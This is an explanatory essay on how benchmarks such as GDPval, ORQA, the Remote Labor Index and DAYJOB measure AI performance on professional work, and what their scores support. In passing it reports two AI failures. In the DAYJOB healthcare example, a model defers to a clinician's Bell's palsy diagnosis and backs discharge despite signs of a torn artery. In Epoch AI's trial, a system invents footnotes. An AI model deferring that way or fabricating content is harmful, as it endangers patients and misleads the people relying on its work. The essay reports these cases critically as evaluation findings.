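The agreement also disappears within occupations. Nine occupations appear in both benchmarks. For GDPval, Krishnan and colleagues could read the results only roughly from a chart, so they sorted them into three ranges:

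| Occupation | ORQA questions | Average ORQA score | GDPval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial engineers | 3 | 94.1% | 25–49% |
| Nurse practitioners | 4 | 82.8% | Under 25% |
| Mechanical engineers | 8 | 67.5% | 25–49% |
| Software developers | 3 | 65.9% | 25–49% |
| Personal financial advisors | 8 | 64.2% | 50% or more |
| Financial managers | 3 | 57.0% | 25–49% |
| Lawyers | 6 | 42.2% | 50% or more |
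| Real estate sales agents | 3 | 32.6% | 50% or more |
| Real estate brokers | 9 | 28.4% | 25–49% |

The average ORQA score is 46% for the three occupations with the best GDPval results and 63% for the five in the middle. The score is 83% for nurse practitioners, the occupation with the worst GDPval result. Krishnan and colleagues see the two benchmarks as agreeing in general direction, but in these figures ORQA scores rise as GDPval results get worse. With so few questions per occupation, this could easily be chance. Still, nobody could use one benchmark's result for an occupation to predict the other's.

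Krishnan and colleagues suggest that models do well on the nurse practitioner questions because the answers come from the CDC and state nursing boards. The opposite may be true for real estate agents, since a model can write an attractive property listing without recalling a state's licensing rules.

### Projects that clients paid for

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects, most of them already completed by freelancers. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had worked there for 2,341 hours on average, and bought samples of their past work. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects include animations, floor plans, web games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few large ones raise the averages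 to 28.9 hours and $633.

An evaluator reads the brief, opens both deliverables and decides whether the AI system's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

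The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Two others completed five. Manus's six were fairly cheap, averaging $287 each. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One video ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

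A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. AI had surpassed the earlier 2.5% within 13 months, so that score was not a lasting limit on what AI could do.

Client acceptance is closer to what an employer cares about than the share of correct answers. But no real client takes part in the test, and the AI system gets only one attempt. Real clients often ask for changes, and a system that fails on its first draft might succeed on its second, so the score may be too low.

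It may also be too high, because the evaluators spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, compared with more than an hour for each GDPval comparison. Eleven minutes is enough to notice that a video is far too short, but probably not to find a wrong deadline in a polished legal memo. As deliverables improve, more of the remaining errors will be subtle ones like the wrong deadline.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Measuring agreement again on models that pass 40% of the projects would be much more informative.

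The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on a client or a team. They warn that a system could complete every project and still do worse than people at the excluded work. The index is organised by type of project instead of by occupation, so Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is weak evidence about whether it could do a lawyer's or nurse's job.

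### Why the first scores were so far apart

In the autumn of 2025, the best model on GDPval won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with experts, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. These were different systems, but GPT-5 was tested on both and had a similar gap, with 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the index.

The figures don't support stricter grading as the explanation. Experts rated GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables "bad" or "catastrophic" only about 29% of the time. If that share holds for all its losses, roughly 80% of GPT-5's deliverables were good enough to use, and a simple acceptance test would have raised its GDPval score.

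Missing information probably explains little of the gap either. GDPval's requests describe the work in detail, but the freelancers also supplied a brief and all the files their project needed.

The remaining difference is in the work itself. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The models of 2025 were good at these tasks. They were much worse at making a video or a 3D model, partly because they couldn't inspect the result properly and correct it. The median project also takes a professional more than twice as long as the median GDPval item, which takes 5 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on GDPval items of under two hours and less often as the items got longer.

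Both scores can therefore be right for the work sampled, but they don't mean that AI could do 47.6% of all professional work or 2.5% of all remote work.

### Problems that nobody assigned

People at work often don't explain what they want in much detail. GPT-5 did worse in the GDPval experiment in which Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The shortened requests were 42% as long as the originals. GDPval's public requests now average 337 words, and 42% of that would be about 140 words, which is still long for an office message.

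Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, go much further. Their 130 items come from professionals in healthcare and finance. The requests are short, the folders are full of irrelevant files, and the request often fails to mention the main problem:

| | GDPval, public items | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
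| Average number of input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Average time for a professional | 6.7 hours | 13.6 hours | 16.6 hours |

In one finance item, someone asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. One share price in the files is in South African cents, but the firm entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended delaying the reports. It then wrote that it had found no other reason to delay them.

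In one healthcare item, a clinician asks for help interpreting lab results before sending home a patient with facial weakness. The clinician is confident it is Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of the face. But the chart also mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, so the patient may have a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a possible vascular cause, but reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and judged discharge reasonable. A person who knows the symptoms of a torn artery could pass an exam question about them and still make the same mistake.

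An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric, which typically has about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median pass rate across the 30 configurations tested was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

With rubrics this long, full-pass rates can make good work look poor. If meeting 90% of the criteria counts as a pass, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate is 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But all criteria count equally, so work with a serious error can pass at a lower threshold. Finley and colleagues point out that a report on the fund could find the $25.7 million overstatement, still allow the reports to go out before anyone had corrected it, and pass at a 95% threshold.

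The results include no score for human professionals, some of whom would surely miss a few of the 50 criteria too. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was made by the same company as the leading model, which could have affected the ranking.

In the same series, Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Either date lets her exclude up to $250,000 of gains, because she will have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose that benefit. GPT-6 Astra answered her question correctly but left out this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five. If the answer key had covered only the question she asked, both models would have received full marks.

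On the 50 tax items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best pass rate, 10.8%, even though an answer can pass by meeting only 95% of the criteria. Surge AI sells evaluations and expert-made training data, so it has a commercial interest in low scores. The published examples are still convincing because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

These pass rates don't estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary requests, many of which contain no hidden problem. If one request in 20 has a hidden problem, a model that never notices could still do well on the other 19. A manager might then be satisfied with the model for months before it made a mistake like the $26 million holding. An assistant that raises an alarm about every file would also be a problem, so Finley and colleagues include criteria that forbid particular errors, such as objecting to a correct share price.

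The items' instructions tell the model to produce its best answer without asking for clarification, whereas a professional would normally ask, for example by phoning the clinician.

### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are generally a poor guide to job automation. Benchmark makers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose well-defined tasks with a clear end, while real jobs are full of vague goals and awkward workflows. The essay's main example is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched the experts within months of the benchmark's release, although the economic effects of AI remained small.

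The author instead chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had really done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI system to do it:

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Forecast of an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about the results of a survey | After about 40 comments, the author still preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
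| Copy a finished article to two websites | The system copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last task is tedious but easy for a person and takes them about two hours. Epoch AI mentions a finding by METR that may explain the failure. The tasks that models can complete by looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than the software tasks they can complete. A single step that requires looking and clicking could therefore stop a model from finishing a job it could otherwise do easily.

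The best reply is that GDPval measures what models can do, and employers can take years to use those abilities. Patwardhan and colleagues say they built the benchmark for this reason, noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. Epoch AI published its essay less than five months after GDPval came out. An early indicator should move before the economy does, so small economic effects by then are no evidence against GDPval.

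Human experts do the grading for GDPval's main results, so the need for quick, automatic grading doesn't explain its tidy tasks either. The Remote Labor Index and DAYJOB also show that benchmark makers can choose harder and messier work if they accept the cost.

This reply addresses the argument from economic effects, but not the three failed tasks. Their weakness is that one person chose them to be difficult, spent less than an hour on each and judged the results. The failures are good evidence that the systems of early 2026 couldn't do that person's job, but weak evidence about anyone else's. The systems have also improved since then. Any employer could run a similar trial in an afternoon as a useful check on a benchmark score.

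Epoch AI points out that a job changes as AI takes over parts of it. For example, if a model writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the staff's work shifts to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Even a benchmark that covered every task in today's job description could therefore make full automation look closer than it is.

### When people use the system

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but in many workplaces a person describes the problem to the model and decides what to do with the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what difference this makes in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study from 2025. They gave 1,298 members of the British public doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose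 what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

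Users often didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and when the model did mention the right condition, many users didn't include it in their answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a model, but these didn't predict the problems that real people had. Benchmarks that use a model to play the client may therefore miss problems that real clients would have.

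The chatbots in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Nurses or doctors would describe symptoms more completely than the public. A benchmark that always supplies a complete case description can't show whether better questions or fuller descriptions help enough.

In an office, the user is often an expert who checks the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time this saves if the expert tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the result isn't good enough:

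expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the share of deliverables good enough to use, for which they take the model's win rate. On GDPval's public items, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a deliverable, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes:

| Share good enough to use | Expected time | Speed compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
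| 12.5% | 467 minutes | 0.9 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 83% | 182 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as the experts, but this saved them only about a tenth of their time. If they kept checking everything, even a perfect model would make them less than four times as fast. The savings become much larger only when experts can safely stop checking, and a win rate doesn't show when that is.

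The calculation also assumes that the expert spots every bad deliverable. About 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, were catastrophic, meaning that using them could have caused serious harm. If nobody caught these and each cost $20,000, the average loss would be about $366 per deliverable, slightly more than the $361 cost of the expert's time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

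### How well work samples predict people's performance

Employers had a similar problem in judging job applicants long before AI. In a work sample test, an applicant does a small part of the job, such as repairing a faulty engine or drafting a letter. GDPval is much the same kind of test for AI systems. Psychologists have measured how well work sample tests predict applicants' later performance, usually by comparing the scores with supervisors' ratings.

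For years, the standard estimate of the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance was 0.54. In 2005, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland combined the evidence again and got 0.33. A 2022 review led by Paul Sackett also gives 0.33, compared with 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions.

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, the applicant with the better work sample is the better worker in about 61% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.42, the figure would be 64%. Much of a person's performance depends on things a short test can't measure, such as effort over many months and relations with colleagues.

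The AI equivalent of these correlations would be a correlation between benchmark scores and supervisors' ratings of the systems' work over several months. The 0.90 correlation between ORQA and GDPval isn't comparable, because it measures how well two tests agree.

People who know a job's rules have usually learned them while training for the job or doing it, so their knowledge is a sign of other skills. A model may have learned the same rules only from text, which is the main objection to giving it exams designed for people. Sackett's review therefore doesn't show that knowledge tests such as ORQA are at least as good as work samples such as GDPval for testing models.

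AI systems are easier to assess than job applicants in one respect, because 50 companies can use the same model. If they recorded how often they accepted its work without changes, researchers could calculate which benchmarks best predict those rates. This would validate benchmarks better than comparing them with each other.

### What to report with a score

Hua and colleagues recommend that makers of benchmarks for knowledge work publish a one-page record with four entries. Here is how it might look for the bakery's lease memo, if a program checks only the deadline for giving notice:

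| Entry | What it records | Lease memo |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work that the item stands for | Advising a client |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role that the system receives | A lawyer with the lease, the amendment, the rent account and some emails, who can't question the owner |
| Required work product | What the next person needs to receive | A memo with the deadline, the cost and advice on the disputed charge |
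| Evaluated result | What the score checks | The deadline |

The first entry can come from the 18 activities that Hua and colleagues derived from O*NET tasks, which include advising, inspection, record-keeping and troubleshooting. An employer learns more from "advising" than from "law", because lawyers also investigate, negotiate and keep records.

Comparing the last two entries is the most useful step. Hua and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for anything that the item's instructions or the benchmark's own claims require but the score doesn't check. The bakery's owner asked what leaving would cost, so the unchecked fee is a gap. The benchmark's makers should either check the fee or claim only that the test measures whether a system finds the deadline.

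Other requirements come only from the wider work around the item. Somebody has to send the notice by courier, for example, but the owner didn't ask the lawyer to do that in the memo. Hua and colleagues call this a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to test, and its makers should state where its scope ends.

Filling in the record takes some judgement. When two of the researchers did it independently for three benchmarks, they agreed fully on 7 of the 12 entries and partly on the other 5. After they clarified the definitions, a third researcher agreed fully with the final version on 10 of the 12. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the record leads to better benchmarks.

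It also deliberately leaves out the number of items and the agreement between graders, so a benchmark with only five items per occupation could have a perfect record. Makers should add the margin of error for each occupation, how much graders agree beyond chance, and any evidence that scores predict results outside the benchmark. Hua and colleagues accept that even a narrow measure is enough for ranking models or forecasting their performance if it has been shown to predict those results in the field concerned.

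The conclusions that a high score supports depend on how the makers test and grade the work:

| Kind of score | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions, as in ORQA | The model knows the kinds of rules that the questions cover | Whether it notices when a rule applies |
| Wins and ties against experts, as in GDPval | Experts often like its work as much as a colleague's when the request is complete | How bad its failures are, and how it copes with a vague request |
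| Share of rubric criteria met, as in APEX-Accounting | It gets most of the listed points right | Whether a point it missed was the decisive one |
| All rubric criteria met, as in DAYJOB | Its work on similar items seldom needs correction on the listed points | Faults that the authors didn't think of |
| Checks by a program, as in AutomationBench | It leaves the right data in the right places | The quality of its writing and advice |
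| Acceptance as commissioned work, as in the Remote Labor Index | Clients would probably accept many projects of the same types | Work that depends on conversation or a team |

None of these scores covers an employer's own files, staff and customers. Hua and colleagues note that studies in a workplace can answer questions about that workplace directly, though the results may not hold elsewhere. A small trial can be informative. An accounting firm could give a system 60 randomly chosen requests from the previous year and have its accountants check the results closely. If they found no serious errors, the firm could be about 95% confident that the system makes one in fewer than 5% of such requests. If the firm handles 2,000 requests a year, it could still see up to 100 serious errors a year.
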